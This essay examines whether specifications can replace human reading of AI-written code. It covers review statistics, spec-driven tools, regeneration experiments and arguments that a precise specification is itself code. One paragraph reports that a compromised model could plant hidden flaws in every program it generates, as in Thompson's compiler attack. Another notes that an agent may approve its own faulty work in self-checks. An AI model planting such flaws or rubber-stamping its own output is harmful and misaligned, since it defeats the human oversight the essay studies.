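# Specifications for AI-Written Code That Nobody Reads

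## What a specification is, and how code came to go unread

A software specification, or spec, states what a program must do. It is separate from the code that does it, which is called the implementation. Programmers have traditionally written both, and when the two disagreed, they tended to go by the code, since the code is what runs. Piskala (2026) notes in *Spec-Driven Development* that a newcomer who asks what a function should do is often told to "read the code".

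Coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are AI systems that plan, write, run and correct code with little human intervention. They now produce code faster than people can read it, and some teams have stopped trying. On those teams, the specification, if there is one, may be the only description of the program that any person has read closely.

### Verification and validation

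Piskala compares two ways to ask an agent for the same feature. The request "Add photo sharing to my app" leaves the agent to guess at formats, size limits, storage and permissions. A short specification settles most of this by stating that users can upload JPEG or PNG photos of up to 10 MB, that the app shrinks each photo to at most 1,024 pixels on its longest side, and that only the uploader can delete a photo. Each rule can serve as an acceptance criterion, a condition that the finished software must meet.

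Suppose an agent builds the feature and a tester tries it out. The app refuses an 11 MB file, shrinks a large photo to 1,024 pixels, and gives Ben an error when he tries to delete a photo that Ana uploaded. The code passes verification, which means checking that the code satisfies the specification. A month later somebody uploads a picture of a stranger's passport. The stranger complains, and the company's staff discover that they can't remove the picture because none of them uploaded it.

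The implementation has no bug. What failed is validation, the check that the specification matches what people want, and more testing against the same rules would never have exposed the gap. A programmer writing the delete function by hand might have stopped to wonder about staff. An agent might notice too, but if it settles the matter by itself, a team that does not read the code will not learn how. (Published usage of the two words varies. The last phase of Piskala's workflow has the name "validate", although its business is whether the code meets the spec.)

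Verification also needs an oracle, the engineering term for whatever decides whether a given output is right. In this case the oracle was the tester, but it could have been a suite of automated tests, an older program with trustworthy output, or a proof checker.

Prose is only one way to write a specification down. The rule about deletion could also take the form of a test, in which Ana uploads a photo, Ben tries to delete it, and the app must refuse. A machine can run that in milliseconds, but it covers only Ana and Ben, and a program that turned Ben away by name would pass. A type, which restricts the kinds of value that a piece of code accepts, covers every case but usually pins down less: it can guarantee that nobody calls the delete function without supplying a user and a photo, and leave open whose photo it is. A theorem can cover every case and the whole rule. For every user $u$ and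 photo $p$, at every moment while the program runs,

$$\text{canDelete}(u,p) \Rightarrow u = \text{owner}(p).$$

This is a formal specification, which means it is written in a mathematical language precise enough for a machine to check code against it. It is also an invariant, a property that must hold at all times. It is still incomplete, because a program in which nobody can delete anything satisfies it. Like the prose version, it also locks the staff out.

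Some people use the word more narrowly. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Birgitta Böckeler (2025), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, limits it to structured descriptions of behaviour in natural language that guide coding agents. She adds that some people now use "spec" for little more than a detailed prompt. Piskala's wider sense, which includes tests and machine-readable descriptions of interfaces, is more useful here because several of the disputes are about which form people should rely on.

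### How reading declined

Developers began accepting code carelessly when the first capable agents appeared. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* describes "vibe-coding", in which a developer states a goal and gets back a block of code that often looks right but doesn't quite work. GitHub considers this fine for quick prototypes but less reliable for serious software. The standard advice among professionals was still to read everything, and Addy Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, gave that advice in 2024. Osmani (2026) withdraws it in *The Code Nobody Reads*. He says every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but nobody has to read each line carefully, and agents can do much of the review. He also relays a post, seen by more than eight million people, from an engineer two weeks into a job at a big company who spent the days pressing enter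 on code that nobody read.

Public GitHub records give a rough idea of the scale. People and agents submit changes as pull requests, which others can comment on before someone merges them into the shared code. Codex alone opened over 400,000 pull requests within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in reasonably popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and 84% had no recorded review by a person.

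In repositories that contained both agent-written and human-written code, about 70% of agents' pull requests and 69% of people's had no recorded review by a person, as calculated from Duma and colleagues' counts. Some of these may still have been read, since people can read a change without leaving a record. But a person who writes a change at least knows what is in it, while an agent's unreviewed change may have had no human reader at all.

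People who do review agent-written code seem to look less closely with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed ten or more agent-written pull requests over seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. If the code was improving, a sensible reviewer would also have approved more of it and commented less.

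Then the volume of code grew. The most often repeated figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after the number had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Claude's share of the merged code rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines and ignores their quality. It is a fairer measure of the reading load, because reviewers have to read those lines.

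A second set of figures covers merged changes across the whole company instead of lines per engineer. Anthropic (2026), in an account of how it rebuilt its system for storing code, gives an average of about 2,500 a day in May and over 30,000 in September. The September figure looks like a peak, because the company's own chart, as described by Willison (2026) in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, shows about 17,000 a day early that month and a high of 30,401 on the 9th. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May average.

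Human review could not keep up with this growth. Even before the growth was at its fastest, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* called review a bottleneck and reported customers' complaints that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes one team's response. Claude writes about 90% of that team's code, and machines now do most of the reading. A classifier rates the risk of each change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it, though some parts of the codebase always require human approval. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

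Those results come from the tool's makers, and reverts reflect only problems that somebody noticed. An app whose staff cannot delete a photo might run for months without a revert. Still, the results are evidence that a team can read much less code without more visible breakage, at least when it has put heavy effort into other checks and quick ways to undo mistakes.

### What code review was for

Reading code did more than catch bugs. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft in 2013. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing for 44% of each surveyed group. Yet only 78 of the comments (14%) concerned defects, and most of those were about minor logic errors. The largest group, 165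 comments (29%), proposed improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused parts. The next largest group was questions and answers about the purpose of a change.

Osmani cites the study to argue that review was never mostly about bugs, and describes the remaining comments as teaching, shared context, better approaches and team norms. That description is less precise than the study's counts, which include only 12 comments specifically about knowledge transfer, although Bacchelli and Bird had not expected such social benefits to show up much in the comments. The number of comments is also a poor measure of their value, since catching one security flaw in time can matter more than fifty remarks about naming.

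Their explanation of why reviewers found so few defects matters more for the subject of specifications. Interviewees said their main difficulty was understanding the change, and one senior developer said that the hardest thing was "understanding the reason of the change". In the survey, programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding. Reviewers sometimes talked to the author in person to get that understanding. So reviewers lacked the kind of information that a good specification contains, even when they had human authors they could ask.

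Wang likewise says that review serves both to find problems and to build a shared understanding of the codebase. Automated reviewers mostly find problems. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), over 95% of their comments concerned defects or code improvements, while people's comments also covered understanding, testing and knowledge transfer. If nobody reads the code, shared understanding has to come from somewhere else, and the specification is the obvious candidate.

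### Three degrees of reliance

Whether people can rely on a specification instead of reading the code depends partly on what happens to the specification once the code exists. In spec-driven development, a written specification comes first and guides the coding agent. Böckeler tried three tools for it in September 2025 and found that the term covered different practices. In spec-first work, developers write a specification for the task at hand and may then drop it. In spec-anchored work, they keep it and edit it as the feature changes. In spec-as-source work, they edit only the specification, not the code.

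Most tools reached only the first degree. Amazon's Kiro looked spec-first to Böckeler. GitHub describes the specifications in its Spec Kit as "living, executable artifacts", but the tool opened a new branch of the codebase for each one, which suggested to her that a specification lasted only as long as a single change request. Only Tessl aimed to keep specifications long term, and it was experimenting with spec-as-source.

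Dropping the specification does little harm while somebody reads the code, but if nobody does, it leaves no readable record of what the program is for. An outdated specification left in the repository may be worse, because it misleads whoever consults it. To counter this problem, called spec decay, Piskala proposes deriving tests from the specification, so that a test fails when the code no longer matches it. Piskala considers this spec-anchored approach the best choice for most production systems.

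Spec-as-source is supposed to remove the problem, because every change to the program starts with a change to the specification. Carmakers already work this way. Their engineers build control algorithms in Simulink, a modelling tool, and generate certified C code that nobody edits by hand. Piskala concludes that specification and code are then "always aligned by construction", but this holds only if the generator is faithful. An agent may depart from the specification while it writes the code, which is implementation drift, and it may do so again each time it regenerates the code. When Böckeler generated code several times from one Tessl specification, the results varied. Osmani argues that nobody can certify an agent the way engineers certified older code generators, so trust has to come from the checks around it.

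### The question and five answers

There are five competing views on whether code that nobody reads still needs a specification that people can understand. They also differ on what such a specification would have to contain, and on what goes wrong when it is the only place where a person decides anything.

- The specification replaces source code: people maintain a statement of what they want and agents produce the rest, so that, as GitHub puts it, "intent is the source of truth".
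- A specification precise enough to settle every detail is itself code, and somebody still has to do the exacting work of writing it.
- People should read a formal specification and let a machine check the proof that the code satisfies it.
- Tests and observed behaviour are enough, a position that the software company StrongDM has taken as far as a rule against human review.
- Engineers must still understand the code they answer for, however good the specification.

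## The view that the specification replaces source code

People read source code to work out what a program does, and machines translate it into something that can run. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (Di Santi, 2026) argues that coding agents make it possible to separate these two uses. People would maintain a specification, and an agent would generate the running program from it and regenerate it whenever the specification changed.

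Replacing source code with a specification is less radical for a team that has already stopped reading code, and a specification is at least short enough to read. It is also the better place to make corrections. Regenerating the code erases any patch made by hand, but a correction to the specification carries over to every later version, including versions in other programming languages.

GitHub adds that an agent can act on a company's security and compliance rules only if they are in a document it receives, and these rules often exist only in somebody's head or in a wiki that nobody reads. It also argues that changing course becomes easier, because the team edits the specification and regenerates the rest. People who don't program can take charge of the specification, too. In Microsoft's internal IT organisation, which uses GitHub's tool, product managers now own it. Apoorv Gupta, an engineer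 there, says that "if the specs are right, then everything falls into place", which assumes that the implementation doesn't drift from the specification.

### A current workflow, step by step

GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* for Spec Kit shows how to build Taskify, a small example app in which a team moves tasks across a board. The full process has nine steps, and the user starts each by typing a command to the coding agent.

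| Step | What the person does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Sets rules for the whole project, such as validating all user input | Applies them in every later step |
| Specify | Describes what to build and why, without naming technologies | Expands the description into a specification |
| Clarify | Answers questions, for example about who may comment on a task | Finds vague points and writes the answers into the specification |
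| Plan | Chooses the technology and architecture | Writes the technical design |
| Checklist | Judges whether the specification passes each check, and ticks it off | Generates checks for completeness, clarity and consistency |
| Tasks | Looks for omissions | Breaks the design into an ordered list of tasks |
| Analyze | Corrects the documents | Reports conflicts and gaps between specification, plan and tasks |
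| Implement | Decides whether to go ahead if any checks remain unticked | Writes the code |
| Converge | Repeats the last steps until nothing is missing | Compares the code with the documents and adds tasks for any gaps |

For smaller features, GitHub suggests leaving out the constitution, clarify, checklist and analyze steps.

The person writes very little of this. The description of Taskify is two sentences long, and the agent writes the rest of the specification, so the person mostly accepts or corrects what the agent wrote. Some of these decisions need thought. For example, Taskify's constitution calls it a "Security-First" application, but its description says that the first phase has no login. Leaving out the login may be fine in a demonstration but disastrous in a product, so the decision has to be made by somebody who knows which one Taskify is.

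The last check also has a weakness, because in the converge step an agent judges whether agent-written code matches the documents. Di Santi warns that a model may approve its own faulty reasoning in this kind of check, and wants the final judgement to come from running the program against fixed tests.

Spec Kit does not require teams to discard code. After convergence, the guide tells the developer to review the code or open a pull request. Spec Kit's *Spec Persistence Models* describes three ways to treat the documents when requirements change, and recommends none as the default. Teams can edit any document and reconcile the others by hand, or keep each finished set as a historical record and start a new one. Only in the third model, the "living spec", do they always change the specification first and derive the plan and tasks from it. Spec Kit's makers use the tool for substantial features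 of the project itself but, according to GitHub's *Spec Kit* page, deliberately keep the resulting specifications out of the project's recorded history, which leaves the code as the lasting record.

Amazon's Kiro has a shorter version of the same process. Kiro's *Concepts* page explains that the agent produces one file each for requirements, design and tasks, with a decision point between phases. Requirements follow a fixed pattern, "WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]". The rule about deleting photos would become "WHEN a user tries to delete a photo that somebody else uploaded THE SYSTEM SHALL refuse". Kiro's *Requirements-First* guide tells people to confirm at this stage that the requirements cover every user scenario and the edge cases. Somebody should ask about staff and the stranger's passport then, but nothing forces them to. Kiro's *Using specs for complex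 work* notes that after reading the design, a person can give detailed feedback or just type "LGTM" ("looks good to me") to move on. A faster mode generates the requirements automatically, though Kiro's *Quick Spec* page recommends the standard process, with explicit reviews, for high-stakes systems and unfamiliar territory.

### Generators whose output nobody read

Developers generated programs from higher-level descriptions long before coding agents existed. With application generators and computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, they described data, business rules, screens and reports, and the tool produced the program. In model-driven development, they drew diagrams or wrote in a small special-purpose language, and a set of rules turned the result into platform-specific code that they often did not need to look at.

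The most useful precedent is GeneXus, a commercial tool for building business systems. Its founders, Gonda and Jodal, say in *Knowledge-Based Development* (2007) that they first wanted a robust data model and considered adding declarative elements only once they had one. They later described the method as capturing users' different views of the data and treating them with mathematics and logic. A GeneXus developer maintains this body of knowledge, and the generator writes the application in Cobol, Java, C# or RPG and works out how to reorganise the database when the model changes. Di Santi says that developers did not read the generated code. In *Remarks on the future of "code-writing software" and its effects on business*, Gonda reports that over 120,000 developers in more than fifty countries do all their professional work this way. This is the company's own count, but even a much smaller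 number would show that people can run important systems for years on code that nobody reads.

They could do so because the generator was deterministic, always producing the same code from the same model, and because each kind of statement in the model had a fixed meaning. Suppose such a generator had a standard way to declare that only the owner of a record may delete it. Once its makers had established that it translated this declaration correctly, every customer could rely on the translation.

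A coding agent gives no such assurance. A language model produces text piece by piece from a set of probabilities, usually with some randomness, so one correct translation is only weak evidence that the next will be correct. Turning off the randomness would not provide that assurance, because nobody has established what the model does with every kind of sentence, and a small change in wording might alter the program somewhere unexpected.

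In return, people get generality, since agents accept ordinary language and need no custom-built generator. Böckeler worked on several model-driven projects early in her career and recalls that the approach never took off for business applications because it brought too much overhead and too many constraints. (GeneXus is at least a partial exception.) But unlike prose, the rigid old languages allowed tools to help authors write valid, complete and consistent specifications. Böckeler wonders whether maintaining specifications for agents might combine the inflexibility of the old method with the unpredictability of the new one.

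### Why write high-level code at all?

High-level languages such as Python and Java exist largely because people find machine code close to unreadable. If the developer never reads the generated code, Di Santi asks, "why keep writing high-level source code at all?" An agent could instead write LLVM IR, a low-level language that many compilers use as an intermediate step between source code and machine code. The team would then choose whatever form of code ran fastest or used the least memory, much as it now chooses which computers to run the program on.

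In an earlier test by Di Santi, an agent wrote an LLVM version of a toy program that ran about 74 times faster than a Python version. Di Santi acknowledges that this does not settle the question. The comparison also favors LLVM, since standard Python is slow and an agent might have gained much of the same speed by writing in C or Rust.

High-level languages are useful for more than everyday reading. The Rust compiler rejects many memory errors that LLVM would let through, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Somebody may also need to read the code after an accident, even if nobody read it before. Di Santi accepts that inspection is sometimes useful and that some fields will need human-maintained code or be legally required to keep it. Di Santi's remaining claim is that source code may stop being the main thing people maintain in most software.

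### An agent rebuilt from 926 words

Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, tried regeneration on a coding agent. A language model first wrote a specification of 926 words, which an engineer can read in under five minutes. It covers the agent's command-line interface, its handling of errors and long conversations, and the loop in which it receives a task, calls tools and observes the results. Monperrus gave the document to Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, with an instruction to implement it in a single Python file. The resulting program then received the same document and the same instruction, and wrote a second program. If $s$ is the specification and $F$ stands for implementing it with a given agent,

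$$\text{agent}_0 = F(s, \text{Claude Code}), \qquad \text{agent}_1 = F(s, \text{agent}_0).$$

Monperrus checked both programs by hand and found that they satisfied the specification. The first had needed no manual edits.

The experiment imitates a traditional milestone for compilers, when a compiler can compile its own source code. But the achievement is smaller than the comparison suggests, because an agent like this one is a thin layer around a language model, and the model supplies the programming ability. The 926-word specification describes only the thin layer, not how to program. Monperrus also reports only one chain of two programs, and leaves open whether the method would work for specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words.

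Monperrus wants reviews of the specification to replace code review as the main check on quality, and says that teams may treat code as a build product to reconstruct on demand. The main industrial example is an OpenAI team that built a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. The team treats its documentation as the reference. Monperrus calls this codebase regenerable but reports no attempt to regenerate it.

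Monperrus also points out a security risk. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compromised compiler could plant a hidden flaw in the programs it compiled, including new copies of itself, without leaving a trace in any source file. A compromised model could likewise plant a flaw in every program it generated, and reading the specification would not reveal it. Monperrus advises teams to use a fixed version of the model and log every run. That would help them trace the damage afterwards, but a person or a tool would still have to find the flaw in the code.

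### Twenty programs from two specifications

Di Santi's own experiment comes closer to what a team would need to know, because it generates the code more than once. It uses two specifications that were frozen for the duration of the experiment. One describes a program that prices orders. It sets discounts of 5%, 10% and 15% at rising thresholds, sets tax rates for each jurisdiction, and requires the program to reject unknown jurisdictions. It also requires banker's rounding, in which an exact half goes to the nearest even number. For example, a $10.00 order in California, taxed at 7.25%, incurs 72.5 cents of tax. The program must round this to 72 cents, whereas the rounding most people learn at school would give 73.

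The other specification describes a program that decides what each user may do. It has nine rules for four users, and any rule that denies a request overrides any rule that allows it. Two rules conflict on purpose. One lets Dave approve changes to the system settings during working hours from the company's network, and the other always forbids it, so the program should always deny his request.

For each specification, the model GPT-5.6 Luna generated ten LLVM programs in separate runs, with randomness on and without access to any earlier version. Di Santi then ran the same tests on all ten.

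| | Pricing | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cases with known answers | 9 | 12 |
| Unknown or invalid inputs | 4 | 8 |
| Random cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total runs for ten programs | 10,130 | 10,200 |
| Programs that passed every case | 10 | 10 |

This result supports the view. The programs were in a language that few people would want to write or read, and all of them passed every case.

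The strength of the evidence depends on the number of programs, not the number of test runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, since $(1-0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05$. Di Santi accepts that ten programs bound the rate only loosely. The tests also have gaps. The authorisation specification requires at least 14 fixed cases, but the results list 12, and Di Santi does not explain the difference. Both specifications require a response within a millisecond in 99% of cases, but Di Santi did not measure speed. Under Di Santi's procedure, a model also wrote test material for the pricing program from the same specification. Separate prompts keep the tests from copying one program's mistakes, but they protect less if the model misreads a sentence the same way both times.

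The largest limitation is that both programs are single functions with no memory. Most business software stores data that a new version must still be able to use. If the first version of the photo app records the uploader's name under "owner" and the regenerated version looks for it under "uploaded_by", each version would work with an empty database. With the old photos, the new version would find no uploader, and nobody could delete anything. Di Santi calls this "regeneration amnesia". The proposed remedy, which follows GeneXus, is for the generator to read the existing database and produce a program to convert it. Di Santi leaves open whether agents can do that reliably.

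### Recovering a specification afterwards

People who vibe-code often write no specification. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) propose recovering one from the finished conversation with the agent. Their system, developed at Meta, gives a model the conversation and the resulting code change. The model writes the purpose, the essential design decisions, and any facts that a newcomer couldn't discover from the rest of the codebase, followed by a list of required behaviours. A second agent, which has seen neither the conversation nor the new code, then tries to rebuild the change from this document.

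To score the rebuilt code, the system uses tests taken from the session, a list of behaviours that a model extracts separately from the specification, and a model's overall verdict:

$$\text{score} = 3 \times \text{tests passed} + 2 \times \text{behaviours satisfied} + \text{overall verdict}.$$

The first two terms are fractions and the verdict is 0 or 1, so the maximum is 6. Across 68 real changes by Meta's developers, the recovered specifications averaged 5.06 and the developers' own summaries for reviewers averaged 4.23. In one case, the developer's summary explained the main idea well enough, but the program rebuilt from it confused a failure to read a record with a failure to delete it, did not compile, and scored 0.5. The recovered specification included the distinction and a necessary build setting, and its rebuild scored 6.

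The average score overstates how well the rebuilt changes did, because the tests count for half of it and were often easy to pass. When Paltenghi and Chandra checked code written for an unrelated task, it passed the tests 51% of the time but the lists of behaviours only 1.4% of the time. The share of rebuilt changes that passed all three checks, 54.4%, is more informative than the average. Further rounds of revision raised the average to 5.74, but the model doing the revising was given the original code and the failed check, and the system kept the best attempt for each task.

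Still, the specifications were on average 5.7 times shorter than the changes they described, and more than half were good enough for a complete rebuild. Paltenghi and Chandra conclude that people could review such documents instead of code, though they have not yet studied whether people can do this well.

The second agent had access to the rest of Meta's codebase, and Paltenghi and Chandra believe it picked up conventions, module structure and build settings from there. They see this as a reason specifications can be short. But it also means the agent relied on existing code for details missing from the specification. A team that threw away all its code and regenerated it at once would lose those details.

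### What the specification leaves open

The most obvious objection is that two programs can satisfy the same specification and still behave differently. Di Santi's pricing specification requires an error for an unknown jurisdiction but leaves open whether "us-ca" counts as "US-CA", a gap that the instructions for writing the tests mention. One version could charge California tax on an order marked "us-ca" and the next could reject it, and both would satisfy the specification. A shop that sent lower-case codes would then see its orders fail after an update, even though nobody had changed a rule.

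One answer is to make the specification more precise. Böckeler did this with Tessl, adding detail to make repeated generations more alike, and was reminded how hard it is to write a complete and unambiguous specification. Monperrus prefers to treat anything undescribed as deliberately undefined, and to find accidental gaps by giving the specification to two engineers or two different models. If the resulting programs behave differently, somebody has to decide which behaviour is right and write it down.

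That is a sensible test, but agreement between versions is poor evidence that a specification is complete, because every version can fill a gap in the same wrong way. Paltenghi and Chandra had their agent rebuild each change three times and measured how similar the texts were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of successful rebuilds averaged 0.89 and pairs of failed ones averaged 0.86, which suggests that a weak specification tends to lead the agent to the same wrong solution each time. All the rebuilds came from one model, so using different models, as Monperrus suggests, might expose more gaps.

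A team can also limit the differences by regenerating less code. Di Santi says that only the part affected by a changed requirement needs regenerating. The shop's lower-case codes would then keep working as long as nobody changed that part of the program. But the decision that makes them work would be recorded only in the code, so the team could no longer safely throw that code away. To make all the code disposable, people would have to find every such decision that matters and add it to the specification. Critics reply that such a specification would itself be a program.

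## The view that a precise enough specification is itself code

Programmers argued that a precise enough specification is itself code long before coding agents existed. People who hold this view can accept that a machine might turn a document into a program. They doubt that writing the document saves much work, because a document exact enough to yield the right program every time has to settle everything that makes programming hard.

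### Dijkstra on plain language

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, argued against instructing computers in ordinary language. Supporters of the idea expected it to shift work from people to the machine. Dijkstra replied that they wrongly assumed the total amount of work was fixed. Communicating across the boundary between person and machine also takes work, and a badly chosen boundary can add work on both sides. He therefore favoured "narrow interfaces", which allow only a small range of exactly defined messages.

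A programming language is narrow in this sense, so a machine can reject many mistakes before the program runs. English rules out almost nothing. Dijkstra thought that the "naturalness" of English came down to the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". The instruction "delete the photos of users who leave after 30 days" could mean that the app should wait 30 days after a user leaves before deleting their photos, or that it should delete photos only for users who stayed longer than 30 days. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) points out that a program has one reading, the one the machine executes. Whoever writes the program therefore has to choose between the two meanings.

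Dijkstra also argued from the history of mathematics, which he said stalled while it relied on words and advanced once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole gave it symbols. He guessed that if computers had accepted only ordinary language from the start, computer science would have consisted mainly of finding a way from there to a well-defined formal system.

The essay ends with Dijkstra's suspicion that machines programmed in native languages would be as difficult to make as to use. People have now made them, so only the difficulty of using them is still in dispute. His argument is also against prose, not specifications. A commenter in the Lobsters discussion of *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* quotes his view that a solid product consists of a program, a functional specification, and a proof that the program meets the specification. Since he wanted all three, he can't have thought that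 the specification and the program were the same thing.

### The Symphony case

The essay discussed there, Gabriella Gonzalez's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), extends the argument from a specification's language to its level of detail. Gonzalez, a Haskell programmer, thinks that advocates of coding agents wrongly believe that a specification is simpler than the corresponding code and that writing one is bound to be more thoughtful work than coding.

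The main example is Symphony, an OpenAI tool that watches a team's task board and keeps a coding agent working on every open task. OpenAI published it as a specification, along with a reference version in the programming language Elixir, and invited people to have an agent build it in any language.

Gonzalez found that much of the document was code in disguise. It lists the fields of each record with their types. It has a "cheat sheet" that repeats the settings on purpose, so that an agent can implement them quickly, and a section of algorithms in pseudocode. It also gives formulas, such as this one for how long to wait before retry number $n$ of a failed task:

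$$\text{delay} = \min(10{,}000 \times 2^{\,n-1},\ \text{maximum})\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

Symphony waits 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, doubling the wait up to a default maximum of five minutes. An English sentence could state the same rule, but it would need the same numbers and doubling.

Gonzalez then gave the document to Claude Code and asked for a Haskell version. The result had several bugs, which Claude fixed when prompted. Even when no errors appeared, the program made no progress on a sample task, which was only to create a blank repository. More detail might have helped, but the specification was already one sixth as long as the Elixir code. Gonzalez compares lengthening it further to Borges's story about an empire whose mapmakers made a map as large as the empire.

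At one sixth the length of the code, the specification was still far shorter than it would be if it had to be as long as the code. Gonzalez would answer that it was short because it was incomplete, but that answer depends heavily on the failed build, and other builds went better. In *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, OpenAI's announcement of the tool, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report that Codex also built Symphony in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python and succeeded every time. They don't explain how they judged success. They also used these builds to find ambiguities in the specification, so the later builds may have had a better text to work from. Gonzalez made one attempt, with a different agent and a less common language. Neither result shows how often an outsider's first build would work.

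Gonzalez's other example is YAML, a widely used format for configuration files. YAML has an extremely detailed specification and a set of conformance tests, yet most programs that read it do not fully conform. This is good evidence that precise documents are hard to follow, but weaker evidence that they are code, since a machine runs code without having to interpret it first.

Gonzalez is more persuasive on the second misconception. People used to write specifications to make themselves think before coding. A company that adopts them to deliver faster has removed the reason for that thinking. Gonzalez suspects that an agent wrote much of Symphony's specification.

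### A specification as a set of programs

The claim about length becomes easier to test with a definition from formal methods. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) treats the meaning of a specification as the set of programs that satisfy it. Call this set $P(s)$. Adding a requirement $r$ can only shrink it:

$$P(s \text{ and } r) = P(s) \cap P(r).$$

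A specification that allowed only one program text would have to be about as long as the code. There are $2^n$ possible texts of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-c}$ descriptions that are more than $c$ bits shorter, so fewer than one text in $2^c$ can be singled out by such a description. For $c = 10$, that is fewer than one in a thousand. Real code is repetitive, so its specification could be shorter, but only to the extent that the code can be compressed.

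Hardly anybody needs one particular text, though. Somebody who wants a list sorted will accept any program that takes a list $l$ and returns a list $r$ such that

$$r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_n \quad \text{and} \quad r \text{ contains the same items as } l.$$

These two conditions permit every correct sorting method, including methods nobody has invented yet. The specification doesn't need any of the code that implements a particular method. A compact version of a fast method such as merge sort takes a dozen lines or more, and standard library sorting routines run to hundreds, mostly for speed.

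A specification for sorting must require both that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. With only the first requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is never out of order. With only the second, a program could return its input unchanged. "The same items" also has to include repeats, or a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. Even a short specification can therefore take careful thought, because a small omission can let a useless program pass.

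Tests narrow the set of permitted programs much less, as the one with Ana and Ben did. *What is a "Specification"?* (2021), from the newsletter Computer Things, gives the example of a program that should find the largest item in a list. A program that returns the largest distance from zero instead would still pass a test on [1, 3, 2]. The newsletter's general definition, that the maximum is in the list and nothing in the list exceeds it, rules that program out but leaves open what to do with an empty list.

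Sometimes the specification is itself a slow program. Pavel Panchekha, who works on formal specifications for web page layouts, defines the Fibonacci numbers in three lines and lists seven ways to compute them. The simplest, plain recursion, is little more than the definition written as code. The others are mostly longer because they are written to run faster.

### Specifications that fix every output

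A team may want something between a loose description and a single program text. It may not care how the program works, as long as every version gives the same answers. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, built a language for writing specifications of this kind. The person writes only constraints, and an agent writes the code along with machine-checked proofs that it satisfies them. The agent must also prove that the specification leaves it no choice of output. For any valid input $x$ and outputs $o_1$ and $o_2$,

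$$s(x,o_1) \land s(x,o_2) \Rightarrow o_1 = o_2.$$

Sorting whole numbers meets this condition, but sorting a shop's orders by date does not, because either of two orders from the same day could come first. The shop would have to add a rule for ties.

Henniger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 specifications for a Sudoku solver, a file compressor, and a virtual machine that runs programs in a small language. Each model wrote a first version of each program and then tried to make it faster. The table gives lengths in lines, excluding comments, blank lines and proofs.

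| Program | Specification | Astra, first version | Astra, faster version | Fable, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 76 | 197 | 448 |
| Compressor | 81 | 72 | 210 | 545 |
| Virtual machine | 166 | 187 | 359 | 1,440 |

The specifications were almost as long as Astra's first versions of the programs, and one was longer. But those versions were barely usable. The Sudoku solver had not finished a set of hard puzzles after 15 minutes, and the compressor crashed on every file in the speed test. Fable's faster solver finished the same puzzles in 0.13 seconds. Fable's faster programs were six to nine times as long as the specifications, partly because the two models write code differently, but much of the extra code was there for speed.

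The specification for Djinnlang's own compiler is 4,088 lines long, and the implementation is 4,715. Henniger and colleagues repeated themselves on purpose so that the checker could catch contradictions, but they also mention that error messages and procedures, which spell out actions in order, take up space. Those parts can't be reduced to a short description of the goal that leaves the method open, because the steps and the wording are what the author has to decide.

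Henniger and colleagues accept Gonzalez's conclusion. They write that once a specification fixes every output, the difference between a specification language and a programming language "becomes essentially meaningless". But they think theirs is a better language to program in, because the author doesn't have to describe a method and contradictions show up before the program runs. Four bugs in drafts of the compiler's specification were found because the agent could not complete a proof.

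Their results also weaken Gonzalez's second complaint about Symphony, that generating code from a specification does not work reliably. Both models produced all three programs in their first runs, correcting their work whenever the checker rejected it. Symphony would be harder to generate, because it supervises many agents at once and Djinnlang cannot yet describe concurrent activity. Djinnlang also leaves the program's speed to the agent, and cannot rule out a program that leaks a secret key through the time it takes to respond.

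### Leaving the gaps open

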